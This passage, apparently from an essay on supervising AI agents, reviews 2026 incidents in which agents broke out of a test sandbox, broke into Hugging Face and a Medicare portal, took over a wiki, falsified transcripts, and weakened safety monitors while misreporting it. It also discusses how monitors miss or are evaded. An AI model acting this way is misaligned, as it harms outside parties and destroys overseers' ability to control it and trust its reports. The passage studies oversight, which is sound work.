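Recording and review can still deter the people who give agents their instructions. Suppose an employee tells an agent to refund a friend's purchase. Microsoft's record would contain the instruction and the login the agent used, and the employee could lose their job. The deterrence inequality applies to that employee as it would to a worker who issued the refund by hand. But Microsoft lets only the agent's owner open the screenshots and messages in the agent's history, and the owner may be the person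 who gave the instruction. To deter such owners, the firm has to switch on the separate audit logs and have someone else read them. There seem to be no field experiments on whether this works.

### What brought the 2026 incidents to light

In most of the cases below, the agents' own records contained clear evidence of the misconduct, but people found it some other way or much later.

| Incident | When it happened | What brought it to light | When |
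|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face's disclosure, then a security alert at OpenAI | 16 and 19 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI's later review of its records | By 12 August |
| Payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | OpenAI, by a method it did not specify | September |
| Takeover of a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Reuters, though some OpenAI staff already knew | By 7 September |

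OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. In late May an internal team saw agents reach the internet from a test environment that was supposed to block access, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected system and let the tests resume, but its leaders did not know about the message board.

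Hugging Face was the first to announce the break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its data. Two days later, a routine security tool detected unusual account activity on OpenAI's systems. Investigators connected the two incidents on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Routine monitoring of account activity thus started OpenAI's investigation, and nobody had yet read the agents' transcripts. METR later used those transcripts to work out what the agents had been trying to do, much as investigators used traders' chats.

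OpenAI already had software that read agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI also used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. If the current version includes those improvements, the next incident will be harder for it to catch than this one.

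The Medicare case took much longer. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

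By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its agents. Most happened in May or June, and Forlini reports that the company discovered or disclosed them only months later. In both the hospital and cryptocurrency cases, the agent questioned in its written reasoning whether it should go ahead, so a reviewer who opened the record could easily have recognised the problem. The most recent case took place on 6 October and was public within ten days, but a single case is only weak evidence that discovery is getting faster.

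The German wiki case is different because the people who knew did not make it public. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over the site only after Reuters reported it, according to the Fortune journalist Nolan (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the takeover for weeks.

These cases cannot show what share of misconduct the records reveal, because the list includes only what OpenAI found and chose to publish. The misconduct is also not limited to one company's models. In a separate set of cybersecurity tests, AISI identified 19 incidents. OpenAI says that only two involved its model and the rest involved models from another lab.

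None of the agents in METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which predates the July break-in, had effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case "if applied". The later falsified transcripts weaken that conclusion a little, although the falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring and given a false account of it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026). Firms would be wise to keep a copy of the record where the agent cannot reach it.

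### From too few reviews to too many flags

Supporters of automated review can argue that it removes the sampling problem. Random reviews will usually miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, whereas software that reads every session will always encounter the fault and only has to recognise it. OpenAI's late discoveries support this view, because reviewing old records in bulk uncovered incidents that nobody had noticed at the time.

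The opposing view is that people still have to judge the flags and act on them, and that there are too few people to do so. If software reviewed a billion runs with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would produce a million false flags, and checking them at five minutes each would keep about 50 people busy for a year. More reviewing would not have helped with the warnings of late May and 27 June, because OpenAI already had them. Even a confirmed finding can wait in a queue. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the agency's security team first saw it almost 36 hours later. The team took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability, and Information Age reports that the prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email.

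Both views fit the Hugging Face case, in which the automated monitors were not running and people did not follow up the warnings they had. For an office whose agents are all recorded, following up warnings will probably be harder than keeping the monitors running, because checking every session with software costs less than having experienced reviewers do it.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, the agents could carry on while a doubtful alert remained unresolved. The company eventually wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. This would save time, but nobody could catch a false alarm before it stopped legitimate work.

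A contact centre could apply a milder version by holding each flagged refund until someone clears it. The software described earlier flags 575 of 10,000 sessions a month, which staff could check in about 48 hours of work at five minutes each. They would stop up to 80 of the 100 improper refunds before they were paid, but 495 customers who had done nothing wrong would wait a little longer for their refunds.
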